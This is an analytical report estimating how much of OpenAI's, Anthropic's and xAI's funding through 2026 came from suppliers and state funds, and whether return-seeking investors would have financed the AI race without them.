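Research on state investors mostly covers what they buy and how those companies perform, and little of it addresses how long they tolerate losses. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) examined about 2,660 private investments by 29 state funds between 1984 and 2007. Compared with funds that used outside managers, funds that politicians helped run were much more likely to invest at home. They also bought into industries where share prices were high relative to profits, and those industries' valuations fell over the following year. Funds with outside managers bought into cheaper industries, whose valuations then rose.

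This is consistent with politicians accepting lower returns in exchange for local jobs or prestige, but they could also be worse at choosing when to buy. State funds in general tended to buy when prices were already high, which does not fit well with the image of patient investors who buy when others are selling. However, the sample ended before most of the Gulf funds' purchases of Western banks.

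In *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015) found that listed companies' share prices rose when a state fund announced a purchase of their shares, but by less than when a comparable private investor bought. This gap was larger when the fund took a board seat, or when a fund under strict government control bought a larger stake. Over the next three years, the companies' sales growth and return on assets declined. They concluded that political influence harms a company's value. On that evidence, a state fund that takes no board seat, such as MGX, should do less damage, although it also has less power to make a laboratory spend carefully.

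Government-backed venture funds usually exist to help young companies at home. Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015), in *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital*, compared companies in many countries. Those with both government-backed and private venture money raised more in total than those with private money alone, and much more than those with government money alone. Markets with more government-backed funding also had more venture-funded companies. Government money therefore seemed to add to private funding rather than replace it. Companies with both kinds of money were more likely to go public or be bought, mainly because they had received more money.

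If Gulf money works the same way, it would give laboratories more to spend while private investors are still willing to invest. The study gives less reason to expect state money to replace private investors who leave, since companies that relied only on government-backed funds raised the least.

### From start-ups to AI laboratories

The investments in these studies were tiny by AI standards. In Gompers and Lerner's data, the average funding round was about $6m in 1994 money. All the rounds over twelve years came to $39.5bn. OpenAI's $122bn round in March 2026 was larger than that total, even after allowing for inflation.

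A manager can quietly keep funding a failing $2m investment, but directors and shareholders will ask about a $10bn one, so a large investor may face more pressure to stop than the studies suggest. However, a supplier whose sales depend on a laboratory has much more to lose from the laboratory's failure than Xerox had from a small start-up's.

Ma found that companies invested in start-ups mostly to learn about new technology, whereas a chipmaker or cloud company mainly wants sales. Gompers and Lerner counted an investment as strategic only if the start-up was in one of the investor's own lines of business, and classed potential suppliers and customers as indirect links. Their results hold when they include the indirect links, but the results do not show how long suppliers in particular keep investing in their customers.

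Another problem is that corporate investors and independent funds may choose different kinds of start-up, which could explain the two-month gap even if both are equally patient. Suppose every investor waits three years before giving up on a young start-up and two years before giving up on an older one. If 65% of corporate investors' failed start-ups were young, compared with 48% for independent funds, the average wait would be 2.65 years for corporate investors and 2.48 years for independent funds, a difference of about two months.

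The evidence on age is mixed. In Chemmanur and colleagues' sample, companies with corporate backing were about two years old when they first received venture money, compared with about five for the others. Gompers and Lerner, using a different database, found that corporate investors bought into slightly older companies. To reduce selection bias in their patent results, Chemmanur and colleagues matched similar companies and tracked each start-up over time, but they accept that they could not rule it out. Their comparison of waiting times had weaker safeguards, because it adjusted for differences between investors and industries but did not match the failed start-ups with one another.

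Selection is even harder to deal with among the leading AI laboratories, because no laboratory similar to OpenAI or Anthropic has raised money only from return-seeking investors.

Even a reliable estimate would describe investors' patience with experiments, but much of a laboratory's spending is a response to its rivals. In Manso's theory, an early failure is worth funding because the team learns from it what to try next. A failed training run may be useful in the same way. If a laboratory loses money by matching a competitor's price cuts, it learns much less, and waiting another year may only bring more cuts. An investor might fund the failed run but not the price war, or might fund both in the hope that the competitor runs out of money first.

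## How much laboratory funding is strategic or sovereign

The patience of strategic and sovereign investors matters more when they supply a larger share of a laboratory's money. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank put up about 90% of OpenAI's $122bn round of March 2026. By June 2026, Amazon and Google had supplied about 29% of all the money Anthropic had raised. Too few of xAI's investors have disclosed what they paid to allow more than a rough minimum estimate of its strategic and sovereign share.

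### What to count

The strategic and sovereign share of a laboratory's funding is the money it raised from strategic and sovereign investors divided by all the money it raised. Both amounts have to cover the same period and the same kinds of funding, but press reports often mix different periods and kinds.

Money paid is a better measure of funding than ownership or market value. Amazon paid $50bn for about 5% of OpenAI, according to LiFO's *Amazon*, whereas Microsoft has paid $11.9bn for a stake that is now 24%. Market values are just as misleading. Amazon had invested only $8bn in Anthropic by the end of March 2026, but it carried its Anthropic preferred stock at about $32.0bn, according to its quarterly report, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026).

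Convertible notes belong in the funding total because the laboratory gets the cash at once, even if the lender never takes shares. Shares bought from employees or earlier investors do not, since the laboratory receives none of the money. Computing credits should be included, but at less than face value if the provider's machines would otherwise have stood idle. Guarantees are best counted separately because they bring the laboratory no cash.

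The hardest choice is which investors to count as strategic. Cloud companies and chipmakers clearly qualify. OpenAI also calls SoftBank a "strategic partner", but SoftBank behaves more like an optimistic, heavily indebted investor seeking returns, so the calculations below give results with and without it.

### OpenAI's $122bn round

| Investor | Amount | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50bn | 41% |
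| Nvidia | $30bn | 25% |
| SoftBank | $30bn | 25% |
| Other institutions, including MGX, Temasek and Microsoft | About $9bn | 7% |
| Individuals, through banks | Over $3bn | 2% |

The three large amounts come from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Nvidia and SoftBank together account for 49% of the round, and Amazon brings the total to 90%.

Amazon's $50bn investment in OpenAI was uncertain at first because $35bn of it depended on OpenAI going public or achieving artificial general intelligence, according to Wealth Professional's *OpenAI’s mega raise tests how much AI hype money can buy*. OpenAI had done neither when Amazon paid in full. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $15bn in the first quarter, $13.7bn in the second and the remaining $21.3bn in July, and that Amazon did not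 explain why it had paid early. Amazon had a commercial reason to help, since OpenAI had agreed to expand its contracts with Amazon's cloud business by up to $100bn over eight years.

Tech Digest said in February that some of the investment might arrive as services instead of cash. LiFO, drawing on the Financial Times, describes Amazon's final payment as fresh liquidity for OpenAI, so at least that part was probably cash.

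MGX co-led the round but did not disclose its contribution, which cannot have changed the strategic or sovereign share of the round much. Even if MGX, Temasek and Microsoft had supplied all $9bn of the other institutional money, that share would have risen only to about 98%, and at least 22 other institutions contributed to the $9bn. Microsoft's part was probably very small, because its total funding of OpenAI rose by only $0.3bn between September 2025 and June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026) gives $7bn for the institutions, which would leave about $2bn of the round unexplained.

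The date of the count affects the share more. Nvidia and SoftBank each agreed to pay $10bn at the start, $10bn in July and $10bn in October, so the three large investors should have paid a total of $35bn by the end of April. If all the other investors had paid in full, that was 74% of the money OpenAI had received from the round.

OpenAI's earlier funding gives a similar result. Microsoft's $11.9bn, the $40bn round of 2025 and the $122bn round add up to about $174bn, leaving out some smaller sums. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft supplied 53% of that. SoftBank paid $62.4bn between April 2025 and October 2026, of which at most $6.6bn went to employees selling their shares. Adding the rest of SoftBank's money to that of the other three companies raises the share to between 85% and 89%.

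### Anthropic's $141bn

Google and Amazon had paid Anthropic about $41bn by 30 June 2026, or 29% of the $141.1bn total for that date in Anthropic's registration statement. Google had paid about $23bn, and Amazon's own reports support $18bn for Amazon. Using the highest press figure for Amazon, $18.6bn, and Google's total of about $33bn by the end of the November listing would give 37%. That share is too high because Google paid $10bn of its total in November, after the date of the $141.1bn figure.

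The announced deals are a useful check on this, because they nearly add up to the official total.

| Money raised | Total | From Amazon and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds and separate investments to March 2025 | $16.4bn | $11bn |
| September 2025 round | $13bn | None reported |
| February 2026 round | $30bn | None reported |
| Separate investments, April 2026 | $15bn | $15bn |
| May 2026 round | $65bn | $15bn |
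| Total | $139.4bn | $41bn |

The table's total is $1.7bn, or about 1%, below the figure in the registration statement. Augment reports that the May round included $15bn that cloud companies had already promised. This is separate from the $15bn they paid in April. If it were the same money, Amazon would have invested only $13bn by the end of June, but it reported $18bn.

Sources also disagree about the figure in the first row. Techzine's *Anthropic raises $3.5 billion with new funding round* gives $12.4bn for the same period because it counts $4bn from Amazon. NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round* puts Amazon's investment at $8bn, which includes a second $4bn that Amazon announced in November 2024. Amazon did not finish paying the $8bn until late 2025, according to capefearadvisors, so that figure includes some money that Anthropic had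 not yet received.

The main unknown is how much Microsoft had paid by June of the up to $5bn it agreed to invest in November 2025. The $1.7bn left over in the table is less than the full sum, so Microsoft had either paid as part of the February and May rounds or had not yet paid most of it. If it had paid the full $5bn, the suppliers' share would be 33%. The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix also joined the May round, and their contributions are not public either.

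MGX's contribution can be estimated from its profit. At the close on 19 November, it had a gain of about $20bn on its Anthropic shares, and shares from the February round were worth roughly four times their cost. If MGX's shares were on average also worth four times their cost, it had paid about $6.7bn for them. A multiple of three would imply $10bn, and a multiple of five $5bn. Some of this money may have gone to earlier shareholders, and MGX invested some of it at the listing, so it probably adds between three and seven percentage points to the June figure.

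The listing slightly lowered the suppliers' share of Anthropic's funding. The seven technology companies bought $26bn of the roughly $105bn of new shares. If Anthropic raised nothing else between June and November, it had raised about $246bn in total, of which Amazon, Google and the other buyers in the private sale had supplied at least $67bn, or 27%. Including the $5bn that Microsoft may have paid earlier would raise the share to 29%.

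### What is known about xAI

xAI raised $20bn in January 2026, shortly before it merged with SpaceX. MGX took part, according to NDTV, and so did Qatar's state fund, but neither disclosed how much it paid. Saudi Arabia's Humain announced its $3bn investment the following month. If that money was part of the same round, Humain alone supplied 15% of it. If MGX and Qatar each paid as much as Humain, state investors supplied 45%.

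xAI's total funding is also an estimate. In a note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, puts xAI's yearly revenue at $3.2bn and its revenue per dollar of capital raised at 0.07, which implies that it had raised about $46bn. Humain's $3bn would be about 7% of that.

Since the merger, nobody can separate xAI's funding from SpaceX's. Saudi Arabia's PIF held SpaceX shares worth about $26bn in June 2026, but SpaceX also pays for rockets and satellites. Rolfes attributes $250bn of the merged company's roughly $1.25tn value to xAI, or one fifth. The same share of PIF's stake would be about $5bn, but that is a market value, and SpaceX received no money for any shares PIF bought from other shareholders.

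### Singapore's funds

Singapore's government owns GIC, which manages much of the country's reserves, and the investment company Temasek. Both are therefore sovereign investors, but they are run to earn returns. GIC led Anthropic's February 2026 round with the hedge fund Coatue, according to Business Standard. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* lists the voice company ElevenLabs among GIC's other AI investments. Temasek has backed both Anthropic and OpenAI.

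MGX also bought at the same price as private funds. It differs from GIC because its chairman is responsible for national security and Abu Dhabi needs American chips.

A count of every state-owned investor would also include some unlikely ones, such as UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money and joined OpenAI's March round. Because the university is public, a test of ownership would group UC Investments with MGX, even though it invests to pay for pensions and scholarships.

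GIC and Temasek are better left out of the main estimate and included only in the broadest one. Neither has disclosed how much it invested. Every $1.4bn they put into Anthropic before July 2026 would add one percentage point to the strategic or sovereign share of its funding.

### Three definitions compared

| Definition | OpenAI, March 2026 round | Anthropic, to June 2026 | xAI, January 2026 round |
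|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: money paid by suppliers | 66% | 29% to 33% | Not disclosed |
| Middle: also SoftBank, MGX, Qatar's fund and Humain | At least 90% | About 34% to 38% | At least 15% |
| Broad: also GIC, Temasek and suppliers' guarantees | At least 95% | At least 44% to 47% | At least 15% |

The Anthropic ranges depend on whether Microsoft had paid its $5bn. The middle row includes $7bn for MGX and nothing for Qatar, whose investment is undisclosed. The xAI figures assume that Humain's $3bn was part of the January round.

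The broad definition counts each guarantee at the most the guarantor could have to pay. For OpenAI, this adds Nvidia's $105bn guarantee for the Ohio campus to both the numerator and the denominator. For Anthropic, it adds the roughly $35bn of debt that paid for Google's chips, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29bn, according to capefearadvisors. These results are upper limits on the effect of the guarantees, because Nvidia and Broadcom expect to pay much less.

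The next table starts with the simplest count, which includes Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. It then changes one counting choice at a time.

| Choice | OpenAI, March 2026 round | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest count | 90% | 29% |
| Leave out SoftBank | 66% | 29% |
| Stop at the end of April 2026 | 74% | 35% |
| Add money promised but unpaid in June | 90% | 43% |
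| Leave out Amazon's unconverted notes | 90% | 26% |
| Add suppliers' guarantees | 95% | 40% |

OpenAI's result depends mainly on the date and how SoftBank is treated. Anthropic's depends far more than OpenAI's on whether promised money is counted, because Amazon and Google could still owe it up to $35bn in June. The notes have little effect, and NDTV Profit puts those that Amazon still held at $6.2bn.

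No reasonable choice reverses the order of the two laboratories. OpenAI's lowest figure, 66%, is well above Anthropic's highest.

### Whose money it is

All these shares are based on the named investor, who may not be the original source of the money. SoftBank borrowed the $30bn it put into OpenAI's March round from lenders who wanted interest payments rather than ownership of a laboratory. If that money is attributed to the lenders, they supplied a quarter of the round, and strategic investors' share is 66%.

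The ultimate source of MGX's money is partly unknown. NDTV reports that its $49bn fund took money from institutions and private investors in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America. If MGX paid $7bn for its Anthropic shares through the fund, and outsiders supplied 60% of the fund, only $2.8bn of that purchase would have been Abu Dhabi's. But some of the outsiders are Gulf state funds, so the sovereign share would have been larger.

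State money can also reach a laboratory through a private fund. The clearest precedent is SoftBank's first Vision Fund, to which PIF and Mubadala had promised nearly two-thirds of the money. Venture funds rarely disclose their backers. Investors other than Amazon and Google had put about $100bn into Anthropic by June 2026. If a tenth of that came indirectly from state funds, the strategic and sovereign share would rise from 29% to 36%. OpenAI's share would hardly change, because so little of its March round came from such funds.

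Hidden investors are sometimes ordinary savers. The listed fund Destiny Tech100 had about 18% of its assets in Anthropic, as capefearadvisors notes, held through a separate company called Magnitude ANC III. The investment firm Iconiq, which led Anthropic's September 2025 round, manages money for Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta competes with Anthropic. It is not public whether any of his money went into that round.

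Counting by named investor is the better guide to a laboratory's next funding round, because that investor normally decides whether to put in more money. Over several years, the original source of the money matters more, because whoever supplies it can stop. SoftBank still bears the loss if OpenAI fails, but its lenders can refuse to renew its loans, and MGX's outside investors can stay out of its next fund.

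### Why published totals differ

Rolfes gave Anthropic's total as $126.8bn in early June 2026, $14.3bn less than the registration statement reported for the end of that month. The gap is close to the $15bn that Amazon and Google invested separately in April, so PitchBook may have left that money out or treated it as part of the May round. PitchBook also describes its total as equity, so it might exclude some convertible notes. Dividing the full $41bn from Amazon and Google by PitchBook's total would raise their share to 32%. But if that total omits the April money, the $41bn should omit it too, and the share would be about 21%.

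PitchBook's figures for OpenAI are less precise. Rolfes estimates annual revenue of $25bn to $33bn and $0.16 of revenue per dollar raised, which implies total funding of $156bn to $206bn. The $174bn total calculated from the separate investments falls within that range.

Dealroom, which tracks start-up funding, publishes a broader total that covers AI companies of all kinds. That total stood at $416.6bn for 2026 when NDTV reported on MGX's fund at the start of July. The large rounds at OpenAI and Anthropic that year came to $217bn, or 52% of it, and including the separate April investments would raise the share to 56%. Dealroom's total does not show who supplied the money.

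Global SWF instead counts what state funds spend. Its figure of nearly $54bn for Gulf funds in the first half of 2026 covers every industry, and much of that money went to companies unrelated to AI. Dividing it by Dealroom's total, which would give 13%, is therefore not useful.

The registration statement is the best source for Anthropic's total funding, but it does not fully list how much each investor paid. More than 300 investors have backed the company, according to PitchBook data cited by Business Standard. Only a few have published the amounts, mostly large listed companies that have to explain such investments to their shareholders. The share of funding from suppliers is therefore better known than the share from state funds, which is more likely to be underestimated.

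### A large share is not proof of need

Anthropic held $112.4bn of cash and $19.3bn of short-term investments at the end of June 2026, as Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports. Without the $41bn from Amazon and Google, it would still have had about $91bn, all else being equal. It still held most of the $126.8bn it had raised, although Rolfes wrote before the prospectus came out that Anthropic had "deployed" the money.

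Amazon and Google had supplied or promised $11bn (67%) of the $16.4bn that Anthropic had raised by March 2025. NBC Los Angeles reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at only about $1bn a year in December 2024, so it could not have paid for its computing from sales. The earlier money, though a much smaller sum, may therefore have made more difference to its survival than the $30bn that followed in 2026.

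A funding total also leaves out offers that the laboratory did not accept. Suppose a laboratory sells $10bn of shares and a supplier buys $9bn of them, or 90%. If the laboratory had $30bn of offers, it could have filled the round three times at the same price. If it had only $10bn, it could not have filled the round without the supplier. OpenAI has not disclosed how much other investors would have bought in March at the price that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank accepted.

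OpenAI's payments to Microsoft complicate the comparison further. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34bn, and close to half went to Microsoft, according to leaked accounts that capefearadvisors cites. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI in one year than it had invested since 2019. OpenAI got computing in return, but after the first few years it had to find money to pay Microsoft as a supplier.

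## Whether return-seeking investors would have funded the same race

Strategic and sovereign money prolongs the race only if nobody else would have provided it. The table compares the five AI cases and the two older booms.

| Case | Strategic benefit | Who bears the losses | Who can stop the funding | Money tied to spending? | When finance tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Cloud sales, rights to the models | Microsoft's shareholders | Microsoft's managers | The part paid in Azure credits | Made its largest investment in 2023; gave up some outside capacity in 2026 |
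| Amazon, Google and Anthropic | Cloud sales, fees, use of their chips | Their shareholders | Their managers, within the contracts | Amazon's last $15bn | Google paid $10bn early in 2026; Amazon bought nothing at the listing |
| Nvidia and its customers | Chip sales, exclusive supply | Nvidia's shareholders | Its managers, until a guarantee takes effect | Guarantees yes, shares no | Bought $10bn of Anthropic; paused some other deals |
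| SoftBank and OpenAI | Possible gains at Arm, a data-centre tenant | Its shareholders, then its lenders | Son or the lenders | No | Paid the last $10bn it had promised |
| MGX and three laboratories | Perhaps goodwill over chip licences | Abu Dhabi and the fund's outside investors | MGX's board | No | Bought more Anthropic shares |
| Telecom equipment makers | Equipment sales | Their shareholders | Their managers and their own lenders | Mostly | Stopped lending in early 2001 |
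| SoftBank and PIF in ride-hailing | Little | Both, and the Vision Fund's other investors | Son and the Gulf funds | No | PIF stayed out of the second Vision Fund |

Return-seeking investors finance most of these funders. The listed companies have shareholders who can sell their stock and lenders who can refuse to lend more. Only MGX and PIF answer mainly to a government.

### Why this capital may prolong the race

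OpenAI has replaced reluctant backers before. When Microsoft would not build fast enough, OpenAI turned to Oracle and SoftBank, and Amazon and Nvidia later supplied most of its March 2026 round. Competition between suppliers makes such replacement more likely, because a supplier that refuses to help may lose the sale to a competitor. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered* reports that Google and AMD were offering cloud start-ups incentives similar to Nvidia's, and that Huang did not want to lose market share.

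But one backer can replace another only if they have different reasons to stop funding. Suppose a laboratory has five possible backers, each with a 30% chance of refusing in any year. All five would refuse about once every 400 years if they decided independently, but could refuse about once every three years if they all relied on the same forecast of demand for AI.

Guarantees are better evidence that suppliers make a difference, because they show how lenders act with and without them. According to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia*, Broadcom guaranteed about 85% of a $35bn chip financing for Anthropic in June 2026 and just under three-quarters of a $63bn follow-up. Nvidia offered its own customers guarantees of at most 25% of a project's cost, but lenders wanted larger ones. Nvidia's $500bn agreement with six financial firms had not yet paid for any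 chips by mid-November. Marc Rowan, who runs Apollo, one of the six firms, said that without a guarantor "access to capital for a large number of neoclouds is going to disappear".

Rowan's firm makes money from these loans, so he has an interest in keeping the guarantees. The comparison is also imperfect, since Anthropic is a stronger borrower than most neoclouds and credit markets worsened over the summer. A guarantee also can't completely replace other investors. Kress said Nvidia's support for the Ohio campus would apply only once financing, land, power and computing orders were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

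Take-or-pay commitments can keep a laboratory spending after its investors lose enthusiasm. Anthropic owes its suppliers about $900bn regardless of who owns its shares. But such commitments may be less firm than they look. According to Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026), Oracle gave notice in September 2026 that it would postpone payments if a large data centre in New Mexico was late, citing force majeure (a clause that excuses a company for events beyond its control). TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports that critics doubt OpenAI's spending commitments because some are not binding.

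### Why return-seeking investors might have paid anyway

Venture funds and mutual funds bought into many of the same rounds as the suppliers, at the same price. Public investors also bought most of the shares Anthropic sold at its listing. The buyers included individuals, for whom Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer, according to Revell (2026), *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

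That does not prove that these investors would have invested without the suppliers, because a fund may buy shares in a laboratory knowing that Amazon or Google will provide the computers. The suppliers' large paper gains also do not show why they invested.

Pressure from shareholders and lenders is stronger evidence against the idea that suppliers will pay almost regardless of return. Hindustan Times reports that Nvidia halved its initial Ohio commitment after its shares fell. Kress's doubts about the deal also contributed, according to Business Today's *Nvidia interim CEO Colette Kress challenged Jensen Huang’s AI financing bets*. SoftBank's banks would not lend against its OpenAI stake until SoftBank guaranteed the debt. In both cases OpenAI or its backer still got a large sum, so the pressure made the deals smaller or safer but did not stop them.

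Anthropic also needs outside money less than it did. After its operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, it made an operating loss of $567m in its latest quarter, compared with about $13.5bn at OpenAI, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months at $33.2bn, which implies about $16.9bn in the third quarter. If the loss was for that quarter, it equalled about 3% of revenue. Anthropic could probably cover a loss that size by spending a little less on research, but it would still need far more money to pay for the computing it has ordered.

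### Who paid during the 2022 to 2023 slump

Venture investment in the US roughly halved between 2021 and 2023 as interest rates rose and technology shares fell. The frontier AI laboratories raised record sums during this slump, mostly from suppliers. One of these laboratories was Inflection, a Californian start-up that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's DeepMind, helped set up in 2022.

| Laboratory | Supplier money | Other money | Suppliers' terms |
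|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $10bn from Microsoft, announced in January 2023 | About $300m of shares bought by venture funds in April 2023 | Capped profits, exclusive use of Azure, part paid in credits |
| Anthropic | Up to $4bn from Amazon and up to $2bn from Google, autumn 2023 | $580m round led by FTX's founder in April 2022, $450m round led by the venture firm Spark Capital in May 2023 | Amazon took convertible notes and became the main cloud provider |
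| Inflection | Microsoft and Nvidia, in a $1.3bn round in June 2023 | Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt and Reid Hoffman, in the same round | Not public |

Google also took part in the Spark round, so venture funds provided only part of the $450m. That autumn, Amazon and Google promised Anthropic several times as much as venture funds had provided in the spring. FTX, Anthropic's largest backer in 2022, had collapsed in November of that year.

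Return-seeking investors could hardly have matched Microsoft's $10bn investment. That sum was about 6% of all US venture investment in 2023, and a venture fund would rarely put so much into one company. SoftBank had made investments of that size before, but it was selling assets and had almost stopped investing after the Vision Funds' losses.

OpenAI would probably have found some other money, though. Exame reports that OpenAI's funding rounds usually exceeded their targets after it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Without Microsoft, it might have sold a larger stake for less cash and trained its next models more slowly. Before ChatGPT, financial investors had much less reason to pay for a supercomputer in exchange for capped profits. Supplier money therefore probably sped up the race and made it larger from 2019 to 2023. Whether it also prolonged the race is less clear, because the laboratories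 might have reached the same point later with private money.

Inflection's case also shows that a strategic investor can take a laboratory out of the race. In March 2024, nine months after the round, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff and paid Inflection about $650m, mainly to license its models. Inflection then stopped trying to build frontier models and turned to selling AI to businesses. Microsoft gained a team that could compete with OpenAI, without having to pay for Inflection's next model.

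### The autumn 2026 sell-off

AI shares began to fall soon after the Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October 2026. On 25 November Anthropic traded as low as $73.85, 11% below its offer price, and an index of chipmakers was more than 43% below its June peak, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

Investors were worried about politics as well as profits. The Democrats won the midterm elections in early November, and many of their candidates had called for limits on data centres. According to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) argues that the sell-off reflected doubts about how companies finance AI rather than about AI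 itself. OpenAI says its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, which is consistent with that argument. The episode is therefore good evidence of how investors react when financing becomes expensive, but it does not show how they would react if customers stopped buying.

Lenders pulled back before most shareholders did. Bloomberg spoke to more than 30 bankers, fund managers and private equity executives in October, and all of them said that raising money for data centres had become much harder in recent months. Infobae, relaying that reporting and Semafor's, describes several different responses:

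- The investment firm Ares refused to make loans for chips, because its chief executive did not know how to judge how quickly they would lose value.
- Carlyle turned down several deals.
- KKR avoided data centres in remote places, which would be hard to reuse when a lease ended.
- The Dutch bank ING tried to sell $500m of data-centre loans, including $25m linked to Stargate.

Borrowers paid more as a result. The yield on the highest-rated data-centre bonds rose from less than 5% at the start of the year to about 7%, and at least 18 riskier financings paid 10% or more. The cost of insuring SoftBank's debt for five years reached 4.66% a year, the highest since October 2022, according to Freedom Bunker's *Musk Says “SoftBank Is Defaulting On Turbine Orders* (2026). The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reported a warning from the European Central Bank that circular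 links and shared ownership between AI companies make their debts harder to understand.

Several companies cancelled or postponed deals, but most of these involved data centres rather than shares in laboratories. The data-centre companies AirTrunk and Firmus, and SoftBank's developer SB Energy, paused or withdrew plans to list on the stock market, according to Mark (2026), in *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off*. Microsoft, a strategic investor, and OpenAI, a laboratory, were also among those cutting back. Microsoft gave up an option to rent more capacity in Texas from Nscale, a British neocloud, in a deal that could have been worth tens of billions of dollars. The Insider's *FT* (2026) adds that Microsoft had already left a $3bn deal with Nscale in England. OpenAI was discussing changes to its capacity plans for 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report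 cited by Freedom Bunker.

### What Nvidia did when chips threatened to pile up

In theory, a supplier gains most from funding its customers when it might otherwise be left with unsold goods. Nvidia was close to that position in August 2026, when Huang told his finance staff that the company faced a glut of the chip wafers and memory it had promised to buy. But he and Kress doubted the returns on some of the financing deals, and Nvidia paused several of them that month. In October Huang told neocloud executives in Berlin that they would need upfront payments from their own customers if they wanted chips.

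Nvidia remained a very large investor. It put $3bn into the search company Perplexity in late October and $10bn into Anthropic in November. Deals that included Nvidia made up 27% of global venture deal value between January and 10 November, according to PitchBook figures in Hindustan Times, though other investors supplied part of that money. UBS estimated that a retreat by Nvidia could take $50bn or more out of the market.

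Nvidia seems to have been choosing stronger customers rather than withdrawing its support. Kress told analysts that customers with weak credit would have to show that they had buyers for their computing power, according to NDTV's *The Bank Of Nvidia Is Becoming More 'Disciplined', 'Rigorous'*. Mint's *Nvidia’s ‘selective’ funding* notes that Nvidia had not announced a withdrawal of support. A supplier that behaves this way would keep supporting Anthropic in a slump but might stop supporting a weaker laboratory about when a bank would.

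Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November, and he may return to financing customers more freely. Two days later S&P said it might lower Nvidia's AA credit rating because of how the board handled the affair, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos*. A lower rating would make Nvidia's guarantees less valuable to lenders.

### Two laboratories, two results

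Anthropic went public during the sell-off. The Nasdaq fell 2.3% on Anthropic's first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Return-seeking investors were therefore willing to fund Anthropic even while selling other AI shares. They might ask for a lower price next time, since anyone who paid $83 a share was losing money within a week.

OpenAI had more trouble. It set out in September to raise $30bn, then scaled the round back. Coatue and the mutual fund manager T. Rowe Price joined a first instalment of about $11bn, according to Mesazhi's *OpenAI arrin vlerësimin marramendës prej 1.25 trilion dollarësh*. The rest was hard to raise. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that an adviser said none of his wealthy clients had shown interest and described "lots of arm twisting"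 with existing investors.

Exame reported that people close to the talks expected SoftBank and MGX to be among the investors. Its list, which may be incomplete, does not include Amazon, Nvidia or Microsoft. If these three suppliers did stay out, they did not act as patient backers who step in when others hesitate.

The two OpenAI rounds also roughly indicate how much the company could raise without its largest backers. In March, investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank put in about $12bn. In the autumn, the first instalment brought in about $11bn, possibly including some from SoftBank. The March figure may understate demand, but neither round suggests that return-seeking investors alone would have given OpenAI anything near $122bn in 2026.

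In 2026, return-seeking investors would probably have paid for most of Anthropic's expansion, and its listing is direct evidence that they were willing to. OpenAI, however, would probably have had to slow down without strategic money. Nobody yet knows whether that money would keep OpenAI racing after all other investors had stopped buying, because at the beginning of December it still had cash from March and some private funds were still buying.

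### Pauses and calls to slow down

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. Axios and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September because of safety problems. Investors in Anthropic or OpenAI could have treated this as a threat to future sales.

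Investors' purchases give only indirect evidence of what they thought. Google, Nvidia and public shareholders all bought Anthropic's shares two months after Amodei's essay, so his call did not put off either kind of investor. But Anthropic had indicated that it would slow down only if the whole industry did, and buyers may have thought that unlikely. SoftBank paid OpenAI $10bn in October, after the pauses, but it had promised that money in February. OpenAI had difficulty raising more that autumn, possibly because of worry about the pauses, the general fall in AI shares or its own losses, and the timing alone is not enough to separate these explanations.

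These purchases do not show whether a strategic or sovereign backer privately pressed a laboratory to go faster or slower. A supplier would have little immediate reason to object to a short pause, because the laboratory's take-or-pay payments would continue. It would have more reason to object to a pause long enough to reduce the laboratory's next order. Financial shareholders might also dislike a longer pause, since chip and data-centre shares fell sharply in November when investors feared that new rules would slow construction.
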